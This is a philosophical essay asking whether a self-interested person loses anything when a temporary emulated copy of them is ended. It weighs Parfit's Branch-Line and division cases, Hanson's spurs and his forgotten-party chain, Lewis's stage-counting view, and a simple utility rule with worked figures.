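# Does running a temporary emulated copy of yourself cost you anything?

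## What is a temporary copy, and what would a penalty for running one be?

A temporary copy is a computer emulation of a particular person that runs for a limited time, perhaps an hour or a day, and then stops for good. The person it came from, the original, goes on living. Nobody can make such a copy yet, but philosophers have long used imagined duplicates to ask what makes someone the same person from one day to the next, and economists and futurists have asked how people would work if duplicates were cheap. Suppose a copy could do a day's work for its original and then end. A purely self-interested person would subtract the price of the computer time from the value of the work before deciding whether to go ahead. The penalty is the further amount, if any, that they should subtract because the copy ends.

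### Emulations and copies

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction between simulation and emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation of a system produces the same outputs as the system from the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation produces them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may catch the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood episode that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a memory. An emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

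The question of whether a copy's ending is a loss arises only if the copy is an emulation. When a clever mimic stops at the end of the day, the original has lost a piece of software, but if the copy has the original's memories and plans, and acts on them for the reasons the original would, then perhaps somebody has lost something. We don't yet know how much biological detail this takes. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells, hormones and the chemicals that tune whole circuits among the things that may or may not matter. The discussion here assumes enough detail for the emulation to think, feel and remember as the brain would. If no computer could ever feel anything, as some readers may think, the problem disappears, because nothing good or bad would happen to the copy.

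By late 2026 no one had emulated a human brain, and Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, denied that anyone had uploaded even a fly. The best-known attempt was a model of about 140,000 fly neurons that steered a virtual body towards food. Eon Systems acknowledges in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that the model largely lacks learning and hormonal changes. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that a rival team soon made a virtual fly move with a network built on a worm's wiring. The 86 billion neurons of a human brain remain out of reach, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *A connectomics milestone*.

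In *The Age of Em* (2016), the fullest account of what people might do with emulations, the economist Robin Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap and works out the economy that would follow. Copying one is easy in that world. Someone loads it into blank hardware, and the copy starts with the same memories and mental habits but has its own experiences from then on. Most of the emulated people Hanson describes are temporary. He calls a copy made to do one short task a "spur". It starts at the beginning of the working day and has ended or retired by the end of it. Many spur tasks take about an hour of the copy's own time. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the worker loses the chance to learn from the task.

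The word "same" has two meanings when we ask whether a copy with all of someone's memories is the same person. Philosophers call exact similarity qualitative identity, and they call being one and the same thing numerical identity. Two new copies of a novel are qualitatively identical because they match word for word, but they are still two books, and damaging one doesn't damage the other. At the moment of copying, the copy's mind is exactly similar to the original's. An hour later the two minds differ because they have been looking at different things. A good enough scanner could establish how similar they are, but not whether the original lives on in the copy, which theories of survival disagree about.

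People don't need to distinguish the two kinds of sameness in ordinary life, because nobody else has a mind exactly like theirs. They care in a special way about the toothache they will have tomorrow, without having to ask whether this is because the sufferer will be them or because the sufferer will have their memories and character. They would have to ask if the sufferer were a copy of them.

### Whose good goes into a utility function

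A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. The numbers need not measure pleasure. Their unit and zero point are conventions, as with temperature scales, so a decision depends on the difference in utility between doing something and not doing it.

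This definition leaves open whose good the numbers should reflect. A self-interested agent's function includes only the agent's own good. Most people's functions also include the good of their children, their friends and, to some extent, strangers. Such people can care about a temporary copy as they would about anybody, without a theory of personal identity. A self-interested agent's function can include the copy's good only if that good is, at least to some degree, the agent's own.

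It isn't obvious whether a copy's pleasure could count as your own. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raises a puzzle for an egoist who cares only about pleasure: if there are twice as many identical copies of them, do they get twice as much pleasure? An egoist who says yes is counting the copies' pleasure as their own, while one who says no has to explain why pleasure felt by a mind just like theirs, with their memories, isn't theirs at all.

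### Four arrangements

A story in Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* shows what is at stake for the copy. Somebody with a deadline at work arranges for a temporary copy, only half listening while the company explains the procedure. They go to bed, wake alone in a hotel room, and learn on a video call with the original that they are the copy. The original proposes that the copy write the first half of the report while the original writes the second, and offers the copy dinner afterwards with their favourite people at their favourite restaurant. The copy will then go to sleep, and the original will carry on the next day with no memory of what the copy did. The copy replies that it still thinks "this might be dying."

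Whether the copy is right may depend on the arrangement, and there are at least four.

(a) The copy and the original run side by side, and someone deletes the copy when the task ends. Each has its own branch, one of the separate lives that follow when a person is copied. Deletion ends the copy's branch, and the original never gets the copy's memories. The offer in the hotel room is of this kind.

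(b) The original is unconscious while the copy runs and wakes after it stops, with none of the copy's memories. For the original, this is like spending a day under anaesthetic and waking to find half a report written.

(c) The copy stops, but its memories go back to the original. If the original is also an emulation and was paused for the day, this takes little new technique, because the operator only has to overwrite the paused original with the copy's final state. It is then hard to say which of the two has stopped. If both were awake all day, each brain has changed in its own way, and someone has to combine the changes, which is a much larger hypothetical engineering task.

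(d) The copy continues to exist after the task ends. It may be archived, so that someone could restart it later, or it may retire, which usually means living on at a much slower speed. In Karnofsky's story, the original offers retirement at extra cost when the copy refuses the first deal. The copy would live among other retired copies, including those of most of the people it cares about. If it refuses that too, it can stay at full speed as something like an identical twin, but neither it nor the original may make a temporary copy again.

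Retirement is cheap because retirees run slowly, and Hanson takes the hardware cost of an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed. A retiree at a thousandth of human speed therefore costs about a thousandth as much per calendar day, but it also gets less than nine hours of experience in a calendar year. Each day of experience still costs about as much as it would at human speed, spread over a thousand calendar days. Forty years of life at that speed would take 40,000 calendar years, so Hanson warns that a slow retiree's prospects depend on how long the civilization around it stays stable.

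An archived copy that nobody ever restarts has no further experiences, just like a deleted one, though strictly no one has stopped it for good. Anyone who thinks archiving removes the loss has to decide whether the possibility of a restart is enough or whether the copy must actually be restarted.

### The rule, with numbers

Arrangement (a) is the clearest case of an ending, so this example uses it, with figures invented for illustration. Suppose one ordinary good day is worth 1, and the original has 40 years left, or 14,600 such days. A copy runs for one day and writes half a report. The original gains 3 from meeting the deadline and saving time, and loses 0.5 on rented hardware, for a net gain of 2.5. The copy's own day is worth 0.6, because it includes hard work and some unease as well as a good dinner.

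Two quantities remain open. The charge for the ending, L, is the amount the agent subtracts because the copy ends, in the same unit of good days. The weight, w, is how much the agent counts the copy's good, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as its own). The agent should run the copy if

2.5 + w(0.6 − L) > 0.

The left side expands to 2.5 + 0.6w − wL. The 2.5 is what the original gets, and 0.6w is the copy's day, weighted by how much the agent counts it. The penalty is wL. The baseline is not running the copy, which makes every term zero.

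The sum for a few values of w and L comes out as follows.

| | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 14,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| w = 0.1 | 2.56 | 2.46 | 1.56 | −1,457.44 |
| w = 1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | −6.9 | −14,596.9 |

A penalty need not stop an agent from running a copy. An agent who gives the copy full weight and counts its ending as a loss of one good day still comes out 2.1 days ahead. The agent breaks even when L equals 0.6 + 2.5/w, which is 3.1 days at full weight and 25.6 days at a weight of a tenth. The last column is for someone who thinks the copy loses everything the original still has to look forward to. Such an agent should refuse unless w is below about 1 in 5,840, so even a faint suspicion that the copy's good is one's own would rule out running it. The decision therefore depends mostly on how bad an ending is for someone who has existed for a day,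 and on whether a self-interested agent has any reason to set w above zero.

The penalty is w times L, so it is zero if either factor is zero. One agent might have L = 0 because it counts the copy but sees no loss in the copy's ending, perhaps because the original carries on everything that mattered to the copy. Another might have w = 0 because it is self-interested and regards the copy as somebody else, even though the ending may be a catastrophe for the copy. Both agents run the copy in the example, and both would report that they lose nothing when it ends.

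The two agents can choose differently when the value of the copy's day changes. Suppose the work is so miserable that the day is worth −3 instead of 0.6. The agent with w = 1 and L = 0 gets 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 and doesn't run the copy, while the agent with w = 0 still gets 2.5 and runs it. Or suppose there is no report to write, and the only choice is whether to spend 0.5 on hardware to give a copy a pleasant day worth 0.6. The first agent gains 0.1 and, if the figures hold, should keep buying such days until the money runs out. The second has no reason to buy even one. So "there is no penalty" is an incomplete answer until we know which factor is zero.

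The rule also deliberately uses a single w for the copy's day and for its ending. A self-interested agent who counts the copy at all does so because the copy's good is partly the agent's own, and it is hard to see how that could be true of the dinner but not of what comes after. One could object that people sometimes care about some parts of another person's life more than others. But someone who wants to count the copy's day at full weight and ignore its ending should argue that L is zero.

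### What the penalty leaves out

Several things that reduce the original's net gain, such as hardware rent and the original's own distress, are easy to mistake for the penalty. If the rent doubles from 0.5 to 1, the net gain falls from 2.5 to 2, but wL doesn't change. Similarly, a person who feels guilty for a week after deleting a copy has had a worse week, whether or not the copy lost anything.

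Any suffering during the run, including dread of the ending, counts toward the value of the copy's day. A copy that spends the afternoon terrified of the evening has a day worth less than 0.6, and including the terror in L as well would count it twice. L covers only the ending. We can isolate it by imagining a copy that works cheerfully, never thinks about the evening, and stops in its sleep. L is whatever an agent would still subtract for that copy.

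Moral duties to the copy are also a separate matter. It may be wrong to create a person for a day's work and then end them, and if it is, the wrong doesn't depend on w. An agent who regards the copy as a complete stranger can still decline to run it for that reason, even though the sum above comes to 2.5 with no penalty. Conversely, an agent may count the copy's ending as a loss of their own even if the copy consented so freely that nobody wronged it.

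## Does the copy live on in the original?

A copy's ending may be no loss if everything that mattered to the copy goes on in the original. Philosophers have mostly studied the reverse case, in which the original is about to die and the copy will live on. Derek Parfit gave the best-known version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and argued that the dying original has much less to regret than most of us would suppose. If he was right, the same should be true of a temporary copy whose original lives on.

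### The Branch-Line Case

In the story, a traveller often goes to Mars by "teletransporter". The traveller presses a green button, and a scanner on Earth destroys their brain and body while recording the state of every cell. The recording goes to Mars by radio, where a machine builds an exactly similar body out of new matter, and somebody wakes up who remembers pressing the button. One day the traveller presses the button and nothing seems to happen. The attendant explains that a new scanner records people without destroying them, and that the traveller can soon talk to the person on Mars over an intercom. But the new scanner has damaged the traveller's heart, and the traveller will die within a few days, though the replica on Mars is healthy.

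In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, the replica tries to comfort the traveller, whose heart will soon fail. The replica loves the traveller's wife, will help bring up the children, and will finish the traveller's book, since he has all the drafts and the same intentions. The traveller finds this only slightly consoling. They can talk to each other, so they seem to be two people. The replica feels nothing if the traveller is pinched, and he will feel nothing when the traveller's heart fails. He will then live for another forty years. The case's name compares the traveller's remaining life to a short branch line and the replica's to the main line.

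Parfit holds that the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, though most of us would call it almost as bad as ordinary death. He accepts that the traveller won't wake up on Mars and that soon nobody alive will be the traveller, but he argues that this matters much less than it seems to.

### Why identity may not be what matters

The argument separates identity from mental links, though the two almost always go together. The person who wakes up in your bed tomorrow will be you, and will also have your memories, character and plans. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), Parfit divides these mental links into two kinds. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as the one between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. Continuity is an overlapping chain of such links. You may remember almost nothing of a particular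 day when you were six, but you are continuous with that child because each year's memories and habits overlapped with the next year's. Parfit calls the two together relation R, and thinks that R, not identity, gives us reason to care specially about a future person.

We can't tell from ordinary life which of the two we care about, so Parfit imagines a case, My Division, that separates them. A man's body is fatally injured, and so are the brains of his two brothers. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. Suppose that each half can support a full mental life, as seems roughly true of some people who have lost half their brain to a stroke. Two people wake up, and both remember his life and have his character.

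The man can't be just one of the two resulting people, since nothing favours either. It's also hard to say that he is both, because they are now separate people who could move to opposite ends of the Earth and later meet as strangers. The remaining answer is that he is neither, but Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" If the surgeons had transplanted only one half of his brain, we would say that he had survived.

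In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit argues that a man who is continued by two people stands in exactly the same relation to each of them as he would have stood to a single survivor. The only reason we can't call either of them him is that there are two. Parfit compares this to a community where children are always born as twins and suffer if they lose their sibling. If some mothers began having triplets, it would be silly for them to grieve that their children had no twin. The children needed at least one sibling, just as the man needed at least one continuation.

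A choice between two operations brings this out. It comes from Speaks (2018), in *Personal identity and division*, a lecture handout. After a terrible accident, surgeons can save you only by transplanting the halves of your brain, and each transplant has a 0.6 chance of success. You may have them try one half or both. If they try both, and the two operations succeed or fail independently, the probabilities are:

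- both succeed: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- exactly one succeeds: 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48
- neither succeeds: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

The probability that somebody with your mind wakes up is 0.84. But if two successes mean that nobody who wakes up is you, you survive only when exactly one operation succeeds, and the probability of that is 0.48. An agent who cares about identity should therefore ask for only one operation, which gives a 0.6 chance of survival, and have the surgeons discard the other half. Hardly anyone would choose that for themselves or for someone they loved.

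One might reply that identity also requires uniqueness. Parfit writes this as PI = R + U, where PI is personal identity and U means that R holds between one person now and only one person later. He grants that U could make a small difference. Two people with the same half-written book can't both usefully finish it, and the woman who loved the man can't give both resulting people her undivided attention. These are reasons to find division somewhat worse than ordinary survival, but they don't make it anything like death.

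### Turning the case round

The traveller's position differs slightly from that of the man before his operation, who will be continuous with two future people. The traveller has already pressed the button, and the replica is continuous with the traveller as they were that morning, before they learned about their heart. To care about the replica in the right way, the traveller has to trace relation R back to when they pressed the button and then forward to the replica on Mars. Parfit thinks this indirect connection hardly matters when the two lives have overlapped only briefly, and he compares the lost stretch to a half-hour forgotten because of a sleeping pill. An overlap of forty years would matter a great deal. He admits that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe.

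Here the roles are reversed. The emulation is on the branch line and will stop this evening, while the original has the forty years. The copy is related to the original just as the traveller was to the replica, through a morning that both remember. On Parfit's view, the copy's prospect is then about as good as survival, except that whatever it learned and intended during the day is lost. In the previous section's rule, the weight w can be high, because before the copying the agent is as strongly R-related to the copy as to tomorrow's original. But the charge L is small, though not quite zero. It should rise with the length of the run, so it should be lower for an hour-long spur than for a copy that has spent a year making friends.

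You may lose nothing by running a temporary copy if its memories return to you. In a passage reprinted in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit imagines an exam candidate who can divide his mind at will. With fifteen minutes left, he separates the two halves of his brain for ten minutes, tries a different method in each, then reunites them and remembers doing both calculations. It is much more natural to say that one person had a divided mind for a while than that two people came into existence, did some physics and vanished. If we describe it the first way, nobody ceased to exist when the halves were reunited.

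All this assumes that copying a mind into a computer preserves relation R in the way that matters. Parfit thinks any cause will do, since we care about the effect. Many philosophers disagree and insist on the normal cause, a living brain. This dispute makes little difference to how much you lose by running a temporary copy. If copying preserves what matters, the copy is a continuation of you, but so is the original, who is still there after the copy ends. If it doesn't, the copy was never a continuation of you.

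A more serious difficulty is that one continuation may not be enough. Parfit says that division could be better than ordinary survival, partly because the two lives together would last twice as long as the one they replace. A man who wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher could be both. But if a second forty years is a benefit, then switching off the copy on its first evening gives that benefit up. An agent who thinks this way loses nothing compared with never having made the copy, but loses a lot compared with letting it live. The loss is small on both comparisons only if a single continuation is all we should want, and the case of division doesn't establish that.

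### Replaced every moment

In *What counts as death?*, Holden Karnofsky credits Parfit with the basic idea but goes further. He thinks a person lasts only a moment, so the person who finishes reading this sentence is a different person from the one who began it, and only memory makes them seem the same. He cares about his future selves as he cares about friends and loved ones, because they share his personality and relationships and will carry on his projects. He thinks that if somebody made several copies of him, he would be all of them in one sense and none of them in another, as is already true of his future selves.

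So the copy at its desk and the original tomorrow morning are both successors whom the agent has reason to care about. Whether the agent loses anything when one line of successors stops depends on what the agent wanted from them. Karnofsky says he doesn't much care, for its own sake, whether his future selves get to exist. He minds dying because it would end the stories, projects and relationships he is part of. The temporary copy's ending doesn't do that, except for anything the copy began during the day and failed to pass on. But he adds that someone could accept his account of identity and still care a lot about whether each future self gets to exist. That person would regret each future self the copy could have had but didn't.

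Constant replacement makes the copy easy to deal with, but it makes self-interest rather strange. If tomorrow's original is someone else, a purely self-interested agent has no more reason to save for retirement than to pay for a friend's. Karnofsky can answer that concern for future selves plays the same role as concern for oneself, and perhaps it does in ordinary life. But then it is no longer clear what "self-interested" excludes, and whether to count the copy depends on how far affection for people like oneself should extend.

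Parfit's own position has a milder form of this problem. In *A Response*, he notes that if replication is as good as ordinary survival, then ordinary survival is no better than replication, and whatever we fear will be missing when we die was always missing. He found that taking this seriously stunned his concern for his own future for a while, until the old belief returned. An agent in that state would see little loss in the copy's ending, but would also care less about the original's next forty years.

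### If you are your brain

Many people think that a person is a living human body, or at least the brain in it, and that a computer program in another room is obviously somebody else. In *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self*, a pseudonymous post on a discussion forum, Usul argues that your consciousness depends on a particular piece of matter. If someone builds a second brain with the same contents, your consciousness stays where it is, and destroying the first brain won't move it to the second. On this view, if you store a recording of your brain and then die in a rafting accident, the recording is like life insurance, which may help your family but does nothing for you.

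If a copy's survival can't benefit you, its ending can't harm you either, so a self-interested agent should set w to zero, even if that ending is another person's death.

This is probably the majority position among philosophers, at least about emulations. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, sent a questionnaire to 7,685 academic philosophers in late 2020, and 1,785 completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the answers that respondents accepted or leaned towards:

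| Question | Answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter that uses new matter | survival 35.2%, death 40.1% | 1,575 |
| Replacing a brain with a digital emulation | survival 27.5%, death 54.2% | 1,016 |
| What personal identity consists in | psychological view 43.7%, biological view 19.1%, further-fact view 14.9% | 1,615 |

The rest gave some other answer. The psychological view is the most popular of the three, yet only about a quarter of respondents thought that a person would survive uploading. Some who favour the psychological view presumably think the brain has to carry the psychology. Others may doubt that an emulation would be conscious, and might answer differently if they had to assume, as here, that it would be. Neither question is about a copy that runs alongside a living original. Someone who thinks uploading is survival could still say that a copy made while they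 are alive is a different person, and Parfit expected the Branch-Line Case to lead people to that view.

The brain view has trouble explaining why the brain should matter so much. Parfit describes a patient whose brain cells all have a fatal defect. In one version, surgeons perform a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of the brain with healthy replicas of the cells. In the other, they remove all the defective cells before inserting the same replicas. Either way, the patient ends up with the same new cells in the same arrangement. Yet if survival requires that the brain itself continue, the patient lives through the gradual version, as a ship survives the replacement of its planks, and dies in the other. The order in which surgeons remove and insert cells seems too minor to determine whether the patient survives.

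The philosopher Mark Johnston replied to this style of argument that a small physical fact can matter because of what it adds up to. The order of operations matters if it determines whether you are alive or dead. He added that if everything consists of particles, and no particle matters in itself, Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing matters at all. Parfit replied that his reasoning applied only to cases where the larger fact is a matter of description. Someone who spoke English and knew how every particle in a body moved would still have plenty to learn about the person, but someone who knew all the physical and mental continuities would have nothing left to learn except whether we use the word "same". I find this reply persuasive against Johnston's second point and less so against his first, because a defender of the brain view doesn't agree that being alive tomorrow is a matter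 of description.

The brain view also doesn't help much when the original is already an emulation, as most workers in Hanson's imagined economy are. Neither the original nor the copy has a brain, and both began the day as the same file. Thomas Nagel held that each of us is essentially a brain, but he allowed for beings of another kind. In an example that Parfit discusses, everyone over thirty steps once a year into a machine that destroys their body and builds an unaged replica. Nagel accepted that it wouldn't be irrational for these people to use the machine if they think of themselves as a series of bodies linked by relation R. Emulations who copy themselves every working day would be in a similar position, so someone who holds the brain view for humans might still accept Parfit's view for emulations.

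### Where a large loss could come from

So far, a self-interested agent has no strong reason to refuse to be copied. Either the copy is somebody else, or it is a continuation of the agent and the original's survival mostly makes up for its loss. It seems the agent could lose a great deal only if they might turn out to be the copy, or if the copying involves two people who both existed beforehand, one of whom soon dies.

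The first is possible if identity is a further fact, over and above the brain and the mental links. The traditional candidate is a soul. A soul can't divide, so when someone copies you there must be a definite answer about where you went. Most believers will assume that the soul stays with the living brain, in which case they lose nothing when the copy ends, as on the brain view. But Parfit points out that when a person divides, the soul might land in one of the two resulting people at random. If yours could land in the emulation, you risk swapping forty years for one day, and even a small chance of that would outweigh the benefit of half a report.

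Nobody could ever check where a soul went, so any figure for the risk is a guess. Both people would remember sitting down to be copied and be sure they were you, and the original's family would notice no difference. Parfit thought that we might have turned out to be souls, but that we have no good evidence that we are.

People who don't believe in souls can be drawn to the same idea. One commenter on Usul's post reasoned that if identity is only memories, someone about to upload should expect an even chance of waking up in the simulation, but admitted to fully expecting to get up from the couch. If Parfit is right, there is no probability to estimate before the copying, because one person will get up from the couch and another will wake in the simulation, and there is no further fact about which of them you will be.

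The other argument for a large loss relies on the American philosopher David Lewis's account of persons. Lewis wanted to keep the common-sense belief that identity matters while agreeing with Parfit that relation R matters, and he did it by changing how we count people. For Lewis, a person is a series of stages, as a road is a series of stretches, and two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Likewise, if you are going to divide, two people already share your body and every thought until the split. With a temporary copy, one person consists of your life so far plus the emulation's day, and the other consists of your life so far plus the original's next forty years. The person who dies when the emulation stops has therefore lived your whole life up to the split, not just the emulation's day.

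Parfit replied in 1976 that Lewis's view doesn't save common sense. Before the split, the present stage of the short-lived person, C1, is R-related to stages forty years ahead, so by Lewis's standard C1 has what matters in survival. But those later stages all belong to the long-lived person, C2. "But isn't this the wrong person?" Parfit asked. He also disliked Lewis's way of counting people, since it makes the number here now depend on what happens later, as though East and West Germany had been two nations even before 1945. Counted this way, a worker who planned twenty spurs for tomorrow would be twenty-one people today.

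Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answered that C1 couldn't have wanted anything more. Before the split C1 and C2 think with one mind, so they can't have a selfish wish on behalf of C1 alone, only a wish about both of them. The weak wish is that at least one of them survives, and the strong wish is that all of them do. The strong wish would go unfulfilled for both, though C2 obviously gets what matters, so Lewis concluded that the weak wish is the one that counts. As a test, he borrowed a form of survival insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which technicians record your mind from time to time and, if you have a fatal accident, play the latest recording into a fresh body. If that would more or less satisfy you, your wish is the weak one. A temporary copy has the same insurance, with the original in place of the recording.

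Lewis's way of counting therefore implies that someone dies, but his account of what we want makes that death much less bad. To get a large penalty, you have to accept his counting and reject his account, holding that two people were present this morning and that we strongly want both to go on. Usul would get no comfort from a recording, which at least shows that not everyone has the weak wish.

Even this combination may not give the agent a reason to refuse. If the agent decides against making the copy, the split never happens and there is only ever one person. If C1 would have been that person, running the copy takes forty years from C1. But if C1 exists only because of the split, refusing saves nobody. The decision to run the copy then ends C1's life, but it is also the reason C1 existed at all, even in childhood.

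## Is ending the copy like forgetting an evening?

Parfit and Hanson both compare a copy's ending to something people already experience when they are awake for a while and later remember none of it. If the comparison is sound, ending a temporary copy is about as bad as forgetting an evening, which few of us would consider a disaster.

### The Sleeping Pill

Some sleeping pills cause retrograde amnesia. Someone who takes one may stay awake for an hour and, the next morning, remember nothing of the second half-hour. Parfit had taken such pills, and Speaks reprints his description in the handout on division. During that second half-hour, the pill-taker remembers their whole life so far, but the memories of the person who wakes up will carry on from the point where that half-hour began. Parfit calls this being on a psychological branch-line, and says the pill-taker's relation to tomorrow's self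 is in some respects like a relation to another person.

If the pill-taker solves a problem that has been worrying them and decides what to do, they will have forgotten the decision by morning. They therefore have to describe it in a letter and leave it where tomorrow's self is bound to find it. Parfit once found such a letter under his razor and had no memory of writing it.

A copy that writes half a report is in much the same position, with the report as its letter. People don't find the pill terrifying. Speaks comments that it would be only a little better if tomorrow's self remembered the lost half-hour.

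That remark compares forgetting the half-hour with remembering it. The rule for running a copy compares running it with not running it at all, so the matching question is whether the forgotten half-hour is worse than going to sleep half an hour earlier. It's hard to see why it would be. If the half-hour was pleasant, the pill-taker still enjoyed it. Only something they began and couldn't pass on can be wasted, such as the solution to the problem if they had no pen. So if the comparison holds, the charge L for a short run is close to zero, and a letter can remove most of what is left.

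Nearly everyone forgets a little of the evening every night. Brad Templeton points out in *Squicky memory erasure story with propofol*, a blog post about sedatives, that we typically don't remember falling asleep, or even what somebody said to us just before.

But the pill-taker's calm is weaker evidence than it looks. They may be calm only because they expect to wake up in the same bed with the same brain, and a copy can't expect either. Anyone who argues that the copy should be just as calm has to show that none of the differences between the two cases matters.

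### From a forgotten party to a spur

Hanson tried to do this in a 2016 blog post, with a chain of cases that starts with an ordinary human. At the start of a party, you take a drug that will stop you from remembering the party after that day. Towards the end of the evening, you could tell yourself that you are about to die, because the person who wakes up tomorrow won't remember any of this. Or you could tell yourself that you will go on and just won't remember tonight. Most people would surely say the second.

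The middle case in the chain is a distant party, described in two ways. In the first, the guest travels to the party and later forgets it. In the second, the guest is an emulation whose original stays archived at home, not running, while a copy goes to the party and then ends. Someone later restarts the original, who knows nothing about the party. The last case is a spur, a copy that works for a few hours and ends while its original keeps running.

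If neither the distance nor the pause makes a difference, we have to give the same answer at both ends of the chain. Either the spur doesn't die, or somebody dies whenever a guest forgets a party. A reader who is certain that the spur dies could conclude instead that the drug kills party guests, and the argument relies on few readers wanting to do so.

Hanson made a more modest claim when he repeated the comparison in a 2017 talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?* He said a spur can think of itself as a new creature with a short life, or as part of a larger creature that won't remember this part. He predicted that emulations would take the second view, "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along." This prediction gives us no reason to think the belief is true, since a belief that makes workers easier to copy could spread whether or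 not it was true.

The start of the chain also has a gap, because no real drug erases every effect of an evening. The guest still goes home with a headache and perhaps a new friend who remembers the party. People with severe amnesia can even learn skills they don't remember practising. A deleted spur leaves no trace in its original. For a fair comparison, the drug would have to restore the guest's brain to exactly its state before the party, and I suspect fewer people would take that drug without hesitation.

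Not everyone finds the forgotten party as harmless as the argument requires. Templeton was unsettled even by forgetting under a real drug. He held conversations under Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam, and afterwards couldn't remember them. He describes the man who held them as a "fork" whose words and acts were going to vanish when the brain rebooted. Templeton thinks that if the fork had known this, he might have believed himself "doomed to a sort of death".

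### Is the middle case really two cases?

An early reply to Hanson, also on a blog, redrew his cases as timelines, which split the faraway party into two cases. If the guest travels, a single timeline goes to the party and back, with a forgotten stretch in it. If the original stays in the archive, the timeline forks into one branch that waits at home and another that goes to the party and stops. The travelling guest resembles the human who took the drug, and the archived original resembles the owner of a spur, but nothing connects the two timelines. It is therefore consistent to say that nobody dies in the forgotten party but that the spur does die.

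For a human guest, ending the copy seems different from forgetting an evening. When the guest forgets, the same brain has gone to the party and come home. When a copy is used, the guest's brain stays in bed while an emulation goes to the party and is later ended. Anyone who thinks that a person is a brain can say that only the second case includes the end of somebody else.

If the guest is already an emulation, forgetting the evening is much harder to distinguish from ending the copy. Suppose that at six o'clock an operator sends a copy of the guest's file to a distant machine, where it runs at the party until midnight, and leaves the same file idle on the machine at home. To make the guest forget the evening, the operator removes every effect of the party from the party file and sends it home. If the removal is complete, that file exactly matches the one that has been at home since six.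 To end the copy instead, the operator deletes the party file and starts the one at home. In both cases, the same mind attends the same party and the same mind wakes up in the same machine the next morning. The only difference is whether the morning's file came by way of the party. If the operator removes the party's effects by overwriting the file with a backup, even that difference nearly disappears.

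The reply therefore succeeds only if the route matters. Its author thinks that a person's brain stays fairly constant while experiences come and go, so we can reasonably regard ourselves as separate from our copies, whose consciousness we don't share. That is a reason to reject Hanson's view of what a person is, but the reply was meant to defeat his argument even if we grant that view, and I don't think it does. If a person is a pattern of information, the two timelines are two descriptions of the same events. Parfit's relation R, the chain of mental links, gives the same result, because nothing the guest thought at the party reaches the person who wakes up in either version. So Hanson's argument fails for people who hold the brain view, at least while they are human, and works for those who don't.

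The reply's author also guessed that Hanson thinks making copies of yourself makes you larger and destroying them makes you smaller. On that view, someone who runs a spur for a day grows and then shrinks back.

One step in the chain is still untested, the one from an original who waits in an archive to one who keeps running. A series of harmless steps can also add up to a harmful change, just as removing single grains eventually destroys a heap of sand. It is safer to compare someone who forgets an evening directly with a copy who is ended.

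### What a forgetter has that a copy lacks

The most obvious difference is that the copy and the original exist at the same time, while the pill-taker never coexists with tomorrow's self. But if the original slept through the copy's run, the copy's day would go and end the same way. If overlap turned forgetting into dying, whether the copy died would depend on whether someone in another building was awake. If anything, the overlap benefits the original, who would lose a day of their own life if they spent it under anaesthetic.

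Overlap does let the copy and the original quarrel. It also leaves two minds that could both go on, which seems to me the most serious difference. If nobody takes the pill, there is still only one person tomorrow, who remembers an extra half-hour, whereas if nobody stops the copy, there are two people, each of whom may have decades ahead. Nobody who forgets an evening gives up a second life, so we can't learn from pills and parties what a second life would be worth to a copy that misses it. At most, we can learn that losing a day's memories is a small loss.

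Someone who forgets an evening also keeps the same brain. A pill that returned every connection in your brain to its state at eleven o'clock would test how much our calm depends on this. The matter would be the same, but it would hold no trace of what you learned or felt in the following half-hour. If you would still take the pill calmly, the reason may be that the matter is yours. Or it may be that somebody with your plans and your family will wake up and carry on, in which case a copy has the same reason to be calm. I think most people rely on both reasons and have never had to choose between them. When the original is itself an emulation, as in Hanson's economy, it has no brain to keep, so the first reason doesn't apply.

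The length of the lost stretch also matters. Half an hour is easy to give up, but a pill that erased the last year would take friendships and skills with it, and perhaps a change of heart about something important. What happened in the stretch matters more than its length. You might regret losing a dull month less than losing the evening you met your future husband. An hour-long spur working through a spreadsheet loses little that isn't already in the spreadsheet.

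Many short stretches can also add up, as in Hanson's example of an emulated plumber. Each day, a thousand copies of the plumber each do a two-hour job, and only one of them goes on to the next day. After twenty years of this, the plumber remembers a life of leisure, with only two hours of work a day. If the copy who goes on is awake for sixteen hours, each day contains 2,000 hours of work and 14 hours of leisure. The plumber remembers 16 of those 2,014 hours, less than 1%.

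None of the copies lost more than two hours. But if the plumber counts each copy fully and treats each ending as a loss of only a thousandth of a good day, the 999 endings add up to a loss of about one good day every day. A loss too small to notice for one spur can make running hundreds not worthwhile, unless each job brings in more than is lost when its copy ends.

The copy and the pill-taker both know what is coming, which is why there was a letter under the razor. But the pill-taker expects to wake up, while the copy may expect no further experience. Whether the copy ought to think "I will go on tomorrow" is the question in dispute, so its fear can't show that it would be wrong to think so. Likewise, if a pill-taker panicked at half past eleven, that wouldn't show that the pill kills people.

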